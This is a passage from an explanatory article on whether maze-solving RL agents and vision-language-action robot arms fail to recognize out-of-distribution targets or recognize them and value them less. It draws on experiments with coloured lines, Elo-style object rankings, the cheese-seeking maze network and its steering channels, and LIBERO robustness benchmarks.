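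The other reading is that the agent's goal is to reach lines but it cannot recognize red ones. The best evidence is that some agents preferred a green line to a yellow gem, even though the gem had exactly the color of their training goal, so lines attracted them. Almost none of the agents in that batch preferred the red line to the gem. An attraction to lines can explain both results if the agents could recognize the green line but not the red one. It would then be wrong to call them color-seekers, because a limit on what they could see would have hidden their goal.

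An agent that recognizes every line but values green highly and red very little could also produce both results. So the green-line test does not show whether the agent fails to recognize the red line or recognizes it and values it very little. To find out, researchers would need to know whether information about the red line reaches the part of the network that chooses actions.

Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measurement that bears on this. They divide an agent into a recognition policy ρ, which turns the image into a shorter list of features, and a decision policy π, which turns the features into actions. In practice, ρ is the convolutional part of the network and π is the ordinary layers after it. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent earns and the best reward possible.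 If V is the expected reward, with later rewards counting slightly less, they split the regret of an agent with parts ρ₀ and π₀ as follows:

$$R^{\rm rec}=\max_{\rho,\pi}V(\rho,\pi)-\max_{\pi}V(\rho_0,\pi)$$

$$R^{\rm dec}=\max_{\pi}V(\rho_0,\pi)-V(\rho_0,\pi_0)$$

Decision regret is the reward an agent could recover by making better use of its existing features. Recognition regret is the reward that no policy using those features could recover. To estimate both after a distribution shift, the researchers first freeze the convolutional layers and retrain only the later ones in the test environment. The resulting gain in reward estimates decision regret. They then retrain the whole network there, and the further gain estimates recognition regret.

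One experiment used small mazes with a locked door in one of three places. In training, the color of the key and door indicated where the door was, but in the test both were always gray. An ordinary agent lost 0.91 of a possible 1.0 in reward. Retraining the later layers recovered 0.65, and only the remaining 0.26 required new convolutional layers, although these figures varied widely. The agent's features usually still showed where the gray door was, but the later layers had not learned to use that information without the familiar colors. A second agent had an input filter that hid the door, so it could learn the door's location only from the color. It lost 0.84, of which 0.61 was recognition regret.

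The same procedure would work on the agents that pass over red lines. Researchers would freeze an agent's convolutional layers and retrain its later layers on reaching a red line against a black background. If the agent failed however long it trained, the frozen features would contain no usable information about the red line. That would be strong evidence that the agent can't recognize the line, and changing what it values couldn't make it go there. If the agent learned quickly, the features would have contained the information all along.

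However, success would not prove that the original agent had the wrong goal. The later layers may help recognize objects as well as assign value to them, for instance by combining features into a signal that a line is present. A failure in that step would count as decision regret, even though the original agent never registered the line as a line. The result also depends on what the researchers reward in the test. If the designers had wanted yellow objects rather than lines, ignoring the red line would have involved no regret of either kind.

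Misperception better describes an agent that uses only the green channel on a black background. The red line has no effect on its network, so the agent cannot value or reject it. Agent-8894 is at the other extreme, since it detected red lines and still preferred green ones. Most of the agents probably lie between these two, with a weaker response to red lines than to yellow objects. In a network that does not separate recognition from valuation, a weak response could mean either poor detection or low value.

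## Ranking objects that maze agents never trained on

The yellow gem and the red line were only one pair of objects, and replacing the red line with a green one changed many agents' choices. Brown and Young tested each agent on every possible pair from a set of 24 objects and found that a single ranking of the objects predicted most of that agent's choices. The ranking may reflect the agent's preferences, but it could also reflect how easily the agent detects each object.

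### Every pair of 24 objects

The mazes were eight-by-eight grids in which each square had a one in five chance of being a wall. Brown and Young discarded any maze with unreachable squares, then put the agent and the objects on random empty squares. Each square took up 16 by 16 pixels of the agent's observation, so objects did not vanish as the thin lines had in the earlier maze.

Every object combined one of four colors (black, red, blue or green) with one of six shapes (cross, plus, diamond, ring, circle or hollow diamond). Green, the circle and the hollow diamond appeared only in the tests. Each agent trained on one rewarded object, or on two in successive stages. Some agents' training mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that earned no reward. Brown and Young trained 298 agents, and their main analysis covers 108.

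After training, each agent faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. An episode ended when the agent reached either object or ran out of time. Most of the objects were new to the agent. For instance, an agent trained only on a red cross had never encountered the other 23.

### One score per object

Brown and Young summarized each agent's choices by giving every object a score, much as chess federations rate players from the results of their games. The chance that the agent reaches object A rather than object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

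$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\sigma(s_A-s_B),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Brown and Young used the Elo scale from chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, but the formula is the same apart from the units.

To check the scores, the researchers fitted them to three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicted the rest. The scores predicted the agent's favorite correctly in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, excluding near ties. The predicted probabilities were off by about nine percentage points on average. Some of that error is chance, since a rate measured over 100 episodes can easily be five points too high or too low.

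An agent's choices were therefore mostly consistent. If it favored A over B and B over C, it usually favored A over C. It could instead have favored C over A, and then no single ranking would have fit all its choices.

### Shapes, colors and objects that resemble each other

Shape usually mattered more than color, but the balance depended on the training object. The agent trained on a red cross strongly favored crosses over red objects. The agent trained on a red diamond strongly favored red objects and only weakly favored diamonds.

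Black had the least influence of any color or shape. Agents trained on black objects went by shape instead. The maze walls were also black, so an agent that headed for anything black would often have run into walls, and color did little to help it find the goal. This suggests that an agent's score for a feature depends partly on recognition, meaning how well the feature helped it locate its goal in training.

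Training on one feature also changed agents' responses to other features, an effect Brown and Young call feature confusion. To predict it, they built a model that describes an agent's training with ten hidden numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. The part that bears on recognition is a table, K, which gives the similarity of every pair of features. If φ marks the color and shape of the training object, φ′ marks those of a new object, and the hidden numbers start at zero, the new object's value as a fraction of the training object's is

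$$\frac{\phi'^{\top}K\phi}{\phi^{\top}K\phi}.$$

Putting the fitted similarities into this formula gives the following examples:

| Training object | New object | Value relative to the training object |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross | 0.63 |
| Red cross | Red diamond | 0.29 |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond | 0.42 |
| Red diamond | Red cross | 0.42 |
| Red diamond | Red circle | 0.74 |

The red circle scores so high because the table lists a similarity of 1.28 between diamonds and circles. Diamonds and hollow diamonds, which share an outline, have a similarity of almost zero. The network may have responded more to solid patches of color than to outlines.

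The similarities improve the predictions. When Brown and Young forced the similarity between different features to zero, the average error on agents left out of the fitting rose from 0.153 to 0.179. A model that gives all three outcomes equal odds has an average error of 0.368. But the formula uses a single number for similarity, which could be high either because the agent mistakes a circle for a diamond or because it distinguishes the two and is attracted to both.

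### The same formula without preferences

A simple illustration shows that an agent with no preferences at all could produce a perfectly consistent ranking. Suppose the agent heads for whichever object it detects first and never changes its mind. It detects object A at a constant rate a, so the chance that it has not yet detected A after time t is e^(−at). It detects B independently at rate b. To find the chance that it detects A first, we add up, over every moment t, the chance that it detects A at that moment and has not yet detected B:

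$$P(A\text{ first})=\int_0^\infty a\,e^{-at}\,e^{-bt}\,dt=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by a turns this into

$$\frac{1}{1+b/a}=\sigma(\ln a-\ln b).$$

This is the score formula with each object's score equal to the logarithm of its detection rate. If the agent detects A at three times the rate of B, it goes to A 75 percent of the time, even though it has no preference between them.

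Such an agent would also pass the test on held-out pairs. Suppose three objects have detection rates of 9, 3 and 1. The agent chooses the first over the second in 75 percent of episodes, and the second over the third in 75 percent. From these two results, the score model predicts that the agent will choose the first over the third in 90 percent of episodes. The detection rates give the same figure, since 9/(9+1) is 0.9. Consistent rankings are therefore no evidence that the agent prefers some objects rather than detecting them more easily.

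The race is a simplification, because the agents see the whole maze and don't have to search for objects over time. But the formula also holds without a race if each object produces a response of some typical strength in the network, the strength varies randomly between episodes according to a Gumbel distribution, and the agent heads for the object with the stronger response. A strong response could mean that the object is easy to detect or highly valued.

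Economists have the same difficulty with people. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) describes a decision maker who may notice only some of the available options, with a probability for each set they might notice. A shopper who notices only brand A on 75 percent of visits and only brand B on the rest buys A three times as often as B, even if they would choose B whenever they noticed both.

Brown and Young call the scores values and preferences, but their main claim is that an agent's training history predicts how it will behave toward new objects. The evidence for that claim is good, and the claim holds whether the scores reflect desire or detection. They do not claim to have shown that an agent recognized the objects it passed over. They also acknowledge that they used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent with a single random seed. Preferences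 varied so much with the seed in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments that any one agent's ranking might look different if Brown and Young trained it again, so averages over many agents are more reliable.

### When the agent reaches neither object

Counting only an agent's choices between two objects ignores the episodes in which it reached neither. An agent that reaches A in 75 episodes and B in 25 has the same ratio as one that reaches A three times, B once and neither in the other 96, even though the second agent hardly responded to either object. Brown and Young included these episodes by treating "neither" as a third competitor with a fixed score of zero. The average object scored below zero, so agents did not pursue most of the objects.

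These outcomes can show that an agent recognizes an object that usually loses. Suppose an agent takes A over B in 75 percent of episodes, but when the other object is one it never pursues, it reaches B far more often than it would by accident. The agent must then be able to detect B, although B might still be harder to detect than A. The agent might be completely unable to detect an object at the bottom of the ranking, which it seldom reaches whatever the alternative.

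We can extend the illustration to include "neither" as well. Suppose the agent can also get stuck, for example by pushing against a wall, and that this happens at a constant rate g. The race now has three entrants:

$$P(A)=\frac{a}{a+b+g},\qquad P(B)=\frac{b}{a+b+g},\qquad P(\text{neither})=\frac{g}{a+b+g}.$$

With rates a = 3, b = 1 and g = 1, the agent reaches A in 60 percent of episodes, B in 20 percent and neither in 20 percent. Dividing each rate by g gives the three-way formula in Brown and Young's model, with ln(a/g) and ln(b/g) as the scores of the two objects. An agent whose goal gives every object equal value can therefore produce the time-outs too.

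If the agent never got stuck but had a fixed time limit T, the share of episodes that time out would be e^(−(a+b)T). The rest would still split 75 to 25.

A time-out on its own has many possible explanations. The agent may have detected neither object, or detected both and been attracted to neither. It may have been attracted to both and moved back and forth between them, as Agent-9510 perhaps did with two white lines. It may also have mistaken an object for a wall, which is especially plausible for black objects.

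When an agent fails to reach an object, aimless wandering is a less likely explanation if the time limit is generous. In the small mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, even an agent that moved at random usually reached an object before time ran out, so an agent that did worse must have been stuck or steering away from the objects. In a larger maze or with a shorter limit, a wandering agent could also run out of time, so researchers would need an invisible-object baseline under the same conditions.

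### Goals that survive later training

Brown and Young trained one agent to reach a blue diamond and then trained it further to reach a red cross. In the tests, it was attracted to crosses, but it was also much more attracted to blue objects and diamonds than an agent trained only on the red cross. Across the agents trained in two stages, features that belonged only to the first goal still scored much higher than they did in comparable agents that had never trained on them.

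This persistence is good evidence that the network could still detect something about the old goal, since the goal could not otherwise have affected the agent's route. It also shows that the old goal still attracted the agent after the reward for it had stopped. But the agent may not have preferred the blue diamond to other objects it recognized. The first stage may have given the network a detector for blue or for diamonds that survived the second stage, and the agent may have headed for anything that set off one of its detectors.

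Agents that trained on more colors and shapes pursued more of the test objects. They may have learned to value more features or to detect more of them.

Earlier training could also prevent an agent from learning about a new feature. An agent trained first on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross was much less attracted to crosses, and more attracted to red, than an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young note that their model resembles a standard theory of animal learning, which predicts blocking. In blocking, an animal that has learned that a light signals food will learn little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food.

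They also compare the effect to gradient starvation, in which easily learned features dominate a network's training and keep it from learning others. The red object's color was enough to find the goal in both stages, so the agent may never have learned to detect crosses. If so, it would pass by a blue cross because it doesn't recognize the shape. But the agent could also get the same scores if it detected the cross and gave it little weight.

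### A ranking with evidence from inside the network

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes another maze experiment, in which researchers looked inside the agent's network as well as at its choices. The agent trained on a game called Heist, where it had to collect a blue key, a green key and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it could reach a gem. The test maze had four arms with one object in each and no locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them. It took the blue key first about 93 percent of the time.

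That figure alone would fit an agent that detected the blue key about thirteen times as fast as the other three objects combined. But the researchers also placed each object in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded the network's activity. The same channels were active for all four objects, but at clearly different levels, so the network's activity distinguished the objects.

The researchers then added a constant to every activation in one convolutional layer. With a constant of +4.8, the agent went to the green key first in 94 percent of trials and still navigated competently. With −5.8, it went to the red key first in 52 percent. Since the altered network could find the green key and steer to it, blindness to green poorly explains why the unaltered agent nearly always chose blue.

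According to the thesis summary, these additions push the network into states it would not normally enter, so they may not work through the mechanism it usually uses to choose. The result also depends on the game, because an agent had to find every key to finish Heist, so training required it to recognize the objects it would later pass over. Brown and Young's agents, by contrast, never had to recognize most of the 24 objects in their tests.

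## A maze agent that tracks the cheese and walks past it

Langosco and colleagues also trained maze agents that had good reason to recognize their target. Each agent was drawn as a mouse looking for cheese, and in training the cheese was always near the top right corner of the maze. In tests where the cheese could be anywhere, the agents sometimes went to it and sometimes walked past the turning that led to it and continued toward the corner.

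Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked inside one of these networks to find out what it registered in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The team had described many of the same experiments earlier that year in an online post with the same title (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), where readers argued about what the results meant.

### Why going to the corner was not enough

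Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen networks, numbered 1 to 15. Network n trained on mazes with the cheese on a random free square in the top right n-by-n block. For network 1, the cheese was always on the same square, so the agent could earn full reward by going there without recognizing cheese. Mini and colleagues mainly studied network 5. Its cheese could be anywhere free in a five-by-five block, so reaching the corner did not guarantee a reward. By the end of training, the agent found the cheese in nearly every episode.

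Networks 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top right five-by-five block, while the networks trained on larger blocks did. This fits the idea that an agent learns to recognize an object only to the extent that its training requires. However, a network that recognized cheese outside that block but gave it no value would behave the same way.

Network 5 has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. Its observation shows the whole maze in 64 by 64 pixels, so the cheese can be in view from the first step. In CoinRun, by contrast, the coin was on screen only when the agent was close to it.

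### Where the routes part

The mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path connects any two squares. The agent starts in the bottom left. In many mazes, its paths to the cheese and to the top right corner start out the same and then split at a square the researchers call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had cheese outside the training block.

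The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes. In the others it usually headed for the corner, but sometimes it settled somewhere else. An agent that always sought the cheese but recognized it seven times out of ten would have had about the same success rate.

To find out what the misses had in common, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. Three distances gave stable results, and the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was longer. The table shows how well the regression predicted the outcome with all three distances and with each one left out. For comparison, always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese is right 71.4 percent of the time.

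| Distance left out | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Cheese to top right corner, in a straight line | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in another maze it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner.

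This pattern probably doesn't arise because shrinking the picture erased the cheese, as it erased the yellow gem. That could happen in some mazes, and the agent would then miss the cheese whatever its goal. But it should depend on how the cheese lines up with the pixels, and so be about as common near the corner as far from it. A network that had learned to recognize cheese only near the corner, however, would produce exactly this pattern.

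### Eleven network channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers moved the cheese around a maze and watched the grids change. In channel 55, the numbers were positive at the cheese's position and mostly negative elsewhere, and the positive spot moved with the cheese. The researchers identified eleven such channels by eye.

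A channel can track the cheese's position without affecting what the agent does, so Mini and colleagues tested whether the channels influence its behavior. They ran the network on one maze, replaced the values in the eleven channels with those from a second maze, and let the network finish its calculation. If the channels affect the agent only by carrying the cheese's position, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is elsewhere in the second maze, the agent should act as if it were there.

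Across 200 mazes, swaps from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for swaps from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Even if the channels work exactly as supposed, the first figure should be below 100 percent, because the cheese's new position may lie in the same direction as the old one. The 11 percent suggests that the channels also carry a little information about something else.

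The researchers also averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes, and repeated the swaps with eleven other channels chosen at random:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered only for the tracking channels, and it mattered less than the researchers had expected. Averaging over the whole maze may hide large changes at a few important squares, because the agent has only one sensible move at many of the others.

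### Changing one number

The researchers next tried to steer the agent by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. They picked a place in the maze and set the matching number in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times the value that real cheese normally produces. The agent often went to that place and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they calculated a score for the direct route from the start to each target square:

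$$P_{\rm path}=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

Here t is the number of steps and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the agent makes the correct move at step i. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which makes long and short routes comparable. In mazes 13 squares wide, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These scores are not success rates, because an agent that made each correct move with probability 0.695 would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move less than 3 percent of the time. It could still arrive after correcting its mistakes.

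Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network must have other ways of tracking cheese besides the eleven channels, much as the CoinRun network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

The edits also failed where real cheese failed to attract the agent. When the researchers edited seven of the channels together, the score was about 0.9 for squares on the agent's usual route to the corner, but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from that route. One of the researchers guessed, in a reply to a reader, that editing about eleven numbers would bring the agent to the top left of the largest mazes about half the time, and to the bottom right about 14 percent of the time.

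This is good evidence against the idea that the agent passes distant cheese because these channels detect it too faintly. If a faint signal were the problem, a signal nine times as strong should have fixed it. However, +5.5 is far outside the range the network normally produces, so later layers may not process it as a clearer sign of cheese.

### Subtracting the cheese vector

In another edit, the researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, keeping the mouse on its starting square. They called the difference in the middle layer's activity the cheese vector, and subtracted it from that layer's activity at every step as the mouse moved through the maze.

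If A(x) is the layer's activity with the mouse at x and the cheese present, A₀(x) is the activity without cheese, and s is the starting square, the edited activity is

$$A'(x)=A(x)-\bigl[A(s)-A_0(s)\bigr].$$

At the starting square this is exactly A₀(s), so the rest of the network behaves as if there were no cheese. Elsewhere it equals A₀(x) only if the cheese adds the same activity wherever the mouse is.

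In 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's movements incoherent, so the cheese vector was not simply damaging the network. The result is also a rough baseline for how the agent would behave if the cheese were invisible. Since the agent rarely turns toward the cheese once its signal is gone, few of its usual visits can be accidents.

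The post introduces this edit as a way to subtract "cheese-seeking", which sounds like removing a desire. Three further results suggest that it works more like a blindfold:

- Adding the vector instead of subtracting it made almost no difference. A stronger desire should have sent the agent to the cheese more often, but an agent that already registers the cheese may gain nothing from registering it twice.
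- A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. A general desire for cheese should not depend on where the cheese is.
- In several mazes, the edited agent moved almost exactly as an unedited agent did when the researchers removed the cheese.

The match was imperfect, and the two agents behaved differently in at least one small maze. Mini and colleagues conclude that the subtraction probably removes the agent's ability to see cheese at one location. A reader of the post was more certain, and pointed out that the same subtraction on the pixels would just erase the cheese from the picture.

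If the edit works like a blindfold, the unedited agent must detect the cheese and act differently because of it. An observer could mistake the effect of the edit for a loss of interest in the cheese, as with the agent blinded to buzzsaws.

### Belief or motivation?

Turner and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivations". A reader asked why they did not call it the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The reader argued that moving the cheese should obviously change the agent's model of the cheese's position rather than its motivations.

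One reply was that several channels encode the position of the cheese but seem to start different computations, which move the agent toward the cheese under slightly different conditions. Channel 42, for example, influenced the agent only in certain parts of the maze, while channel 88 worked much like channel 55.

Another reply questioned the distinction itself. Its author wrote that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the network's calculation attracts the agent to a place that tracks the cheese. That calculation consists of simple operations, none of which looks like a motivation on its own. On this view, changing where the agent takes the cheese to be is one way of changing its motivation.

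The reader accepted that motivations must be made of simple parts, but thought the distinction still mattered in practice, because changing a belief in an agent that makes complicated plans would not reliably produce a chosen kind of behavior. The reader would keep the word "values" for parts that allow that kind of control. The researcher agreed that their method was not a practical way to control very capable systems and said that controlling them was not its main purpose.

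The channel itself is better described as a belief. An agent trained to avoid cheese would also need to know where it was, and could use an identical channel. The layers that follow would determine whether the cheese attracted or repelled the agent. This reading fits less well with the finding that large values moved the agent more effectively than ordinary ones, which led the researchers to choose +5.5. If the channel only recorded position, a larger value should not have a stronger effect, though the network may treat it as stronger evidence of cheese.

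The dispute has little bearing on whether the agent recognizes the cheese. Both sides accept that these channels tell later layers where it is.

### Does straight-line distance affect recognition or valuation?

If the agent had simply learned to collect its reward quickly, its behavior should depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not on the straight-line distance through the walls. Straight-line distance did have an effect, which Turner and colleagues took as a sign that cheese attracts the agent more when it is visually close.

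Distance from the mouse probably doesn't weaken the network's recognition of the cheese, because the cheese signal in the middle layer is unlikely to fade as the mouse moves away. Each convolutional layer combines only nearby cells, so halfway through the network, the activity at the cheese's position depends only on the surrounding part of the picture, and a mouse far enough away cannot affect it.

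The effect must then arise in later layers, which combine the positions of the mouse and the cheese. These layers may give nearby cheese more value. They may also have trouble carrying the signal across the maze, since each layer passes it along only a short distance. In that case the agent would detect the cheese but be unable to use that information from where it stood, so the cause would be neither a low value for cheese nor a failure to detect it.

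The effect of straight-line distance may not be real. Straight-line distance is closely correlated with steps (0.886), and leaving it out lowers the regression's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, leaving it out did not lower accuracy. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on each network from 3 to 15. Steps and distance from the corner had the expected effect in all thirteen, but straight-line distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

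The effect of steps is better supported. When the researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path, the agent became less likely to make its first move toward the cheese. Accumulated mistakes cannot explain that change, though they could account for part of the overall effect, because the agent samples its moves from their probabilities and a longer route gives it more chances to go wrong.

### Channels that give directions

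Another researcher later traced the failure to the last convolutional layer of the same network. They compared mazes that differed by a single wall, which changed whether the agent had to go up or right to reach the cheese. In channel 121, the activity added up to about 36 when the path led up and to 10 or less when it led in another direction. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for paths that led right.

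These channels appear to give the agent directions, and outside the training conditions the directions were often wrong. The researcher collected large mazes where the mouse stood on the decision square and channel 73 was highly active:

| What happened | Cheese in the training block | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Agent went right, toward the cheese | 98% | 33% |
| Agent went right, toward the corner | 0% | 65% |
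| Agent did not go right | 2% | 2% |

High activity in the channel predicted the agent's move equally well in both conditions, but the move led to a different place in each. Channel 121 behaved in nearly the same way, and was less likely to indicate the way to the cheese when the cheese was farther from the corner.

A reader of the original post asked why distance from the corner should matter, since a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere. One of the researchers replied that, by that reasoning, the mouse's tendency to go to the top right should also be surprising. Convolutional layers pick up some information about position, as in *Bigfish*. The direction channels show that the difference between corner and cheese affects the network before its final, position-specific layers.

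To check that channel 121 influenced the agent, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The agent's success rate rose from 40 to 52 percent without retraining. An agent with a weaker tendency to go up will end up in the bottom right more often even if it cannot detect cheese, so the increase does not prove that the network had already detected the cheese's location and that channel 121 had been steering the agent away from it. Repeating the test with invisible cheese would show how much of the gain was accidental.

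The direction "go up" does not specify a target. During training, the directions to the corner and to the cheese were the same for most of the route, so the network could use one set of channels for both. With the cheese elsewhere, the channels may give directions to the corner because the corner attracts the agent more, or because the network never learned to work out a route to anywhere else. The researcher found where in the network the wrong directions arise but did not settle why the channels become active for the corner.

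### A maze with several targets

Researchers at the University of Cape Town wanted to extend this work to an agent with several targets, so they studied the key-collecting agent in Heist. In the later convolutional layers, they found only channels that all the objects shared, and no equivalent of the cheese channels.

They checked whether the channels contained more specialized signals by training sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activity in terms of a larger number of units, each intended to stand for one thing. The new units still responded to several objects. Yet a simple classifier identified the object the agent had to collect next with 99.3 percent accuracy from the activity of the third layer, where this information was spread over shared channels.

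The lack of a dedicated channel therefore does not show that an agent cannot detect an object. The Heist network had 5 convolutional layers instead of 15, so the number of targets may not be the only reason for the difference. Its first layer did contain channels that each detected a particular object, but the next layer combined their signals.

The Heist agent may also help explain why the mouse leaves the cheese behind. Activity in the Heist agent's network was strongly negative at the parts of the maze it still had to visit, and rose toward zero as it collected each object. When the researchers set this activity to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze, the agent went to the fourth and avoided the others, whichever objects they held. The edit targeted locations rather than a kind of object, so an agent can pass over an object because of where it is. The mouse's network might similarly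 register the cheese but not mark that part of the maze as a place to visit, though nobody has shown that the two networks work alike.

### How much room is left for misperception

The agent is not generally blind to moved cheese, since it reaches most of it and nearly stops turning toward it when researchers remove the signal. Misperception could still explain the roughly 1,500 mazes where it missed, if it failed to recognize the cheese in those mazes. The tracking channels make that unlikely for the first half of the network, since they followed the cheese well outside the training block. But the researchers judged this by eye from examples. Comparing activity at the cheese's position between mazes where the agent reached the cheese and mazes where it missed would give stronger evidence.

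The later layers are harder to judge. During training they received cheese signals only from the top right block, so they may not treat a signal from elsewhere as cheese. Recognition would then fail in the later layers, a possibility also left open in CoinRun, where the coin lost credit. Alternatively, the agent may recognize the distant cheese but be more attracted to the corner, or it may be attracted to the cheese but unable to find the way.

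If misperception explains the failure, it must therefore occur after the middle of the network. The cheese's position is available up to that point, and in most mazes the later layers use it to reach the cheese.

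## Robot arms that reach for where an object used to be

Researchers had to infer the maze agents' goals from rewards and behavior because those agents received no instructions, but a robot arm can receive its goal in words. A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into arm movements. Engineers usually build one from a vision-language model, which has already learned from pictures and text to find named objects in an image. They then train it largely on demonstrations (recordings of an arm carrying out tasks) until it produces similar movements for similar images and instructions.

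Many researchers test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In one group of ten tasks, the arm must pick up a named grocery item and put it in a basket, with five other items nearby. The named item is in almost the same place in every demonstration of its task. When researchers move it before a test, the arm often reaches toward the old place. The network may have failed to locate the item, or it may have located it and sent the arm to the old place anyway.

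### Soup in place of salad dressing

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, pointed out that LIBERO's test scenes differ from its training scenes only by shifts too small for a person to notice. They built a version with larger changes to the objects' color, texture, size or position, the wording of the instruction, the task, or the surroundings. They tested the models OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5.

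The models' success rate was above 90 percent on the standard tasks, but often close to zero when the positions or the task changed. In one group of tasks with new positions, π0.5 succeeded 38 percent of the time, while the other two models never did.

In one task, the instruction was to pick up the salad dressing. When the researchers replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they took the dressing away, the arm closed its gripper on air where the dressing usually stood. When they changed the instruction to "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm still picked up the dressing. Even when they moved the target only slightly, the arm reached toward the target's old position.

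Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policy "does not perform online spatial reasoning or object localization". The grasp at empty air is good evidence that the arm can reach for the dressing's usual place without recognizing the dressing. But it doesn't show that the network would fail to locate the dressing elsewhere on the table. The grasp at the soup is also ambiguous, because the network could have mistaken the soup for the dressing.

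### Camera, light, texture and layout

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, measured the effects of different visual changes separately. The table gives success rates for five of their ten models:

| Model | No change | Camera moved | New lighting | New background texture | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 77.1% |
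| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 72.3% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 76.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 70.4% |

Moving the camera reduced the performance of these five models the most. The objects stay where they were on the table but appear elsewhere in the picture. The network has to convert a position in the picture into a movement of the arm, and what it learned from the old viewpoint gives the wrong movement from the new one. The arm could therefore miss an object even if the network had the right goal and had recognized the object and located it in the picture.

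The better models coped well with new lighting and textures. They may have recognized the objects despite the changes, but an arm that went to a memorized place would cope just as well. Fei and colleagues replaced the camera images with black frames to see how much the models relied on vision. Success fell almost to zero when every camera was black, but three models still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 percent of tests when only the main camera was black and they could use the camera on the arm's wrist. This result is consistent with an arm that starts toward a familiar place without needing a view of the whole table and uses the wrist camera to adjust its grip.

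The layout tests combined two changes, adding unfamiliar objects and moving the target. For five of the models, including π0, the extra objects made little difference, but moving the target sharply lowered success. Fei and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned where the target usually is rather than what it is.

Newer models score higher, but not on every change. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5 has a success rate of 84.6 percent on the whole benchmark and loses only 0.8 points under new lighting. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent for its own model, but only 60.9 percent with the camera moved and 58.4 percent with a new layout.

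### Following the scene or following the instruction

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network that sends the arm to the old place can still locate the moved object. They recorded where the gripper first closed, which indicates where the arm was heading even if it later dropped the object.

In an early test of what determined that destination, they swapped the positions of the requested item and another item but kept the instruction the same. Five of the six models then closed the gripper at the requested item's usual place in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the item itself. Either the familiar scene or the familiar instruction could have caused this, since both were associated with that place.

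In another test, they left the scene alone and asked for a different item in it. They chose scenes where three places were distinct: the place of the scene's original target, the usual place of the newly requested item, and the place where that item now stood. The table shows where the gripper first closed in both tests:

| Model | Item moved: on the item | Item moved: at its usual place | New request: at the scene's original target | New request: at the requested item's usual place |
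|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 100% | 83.5% | 15% |
| π0-FAST | 0% | 99.5% | 1.5% | 95.5% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 98.5% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 60.5% | 18% | 78.5% |

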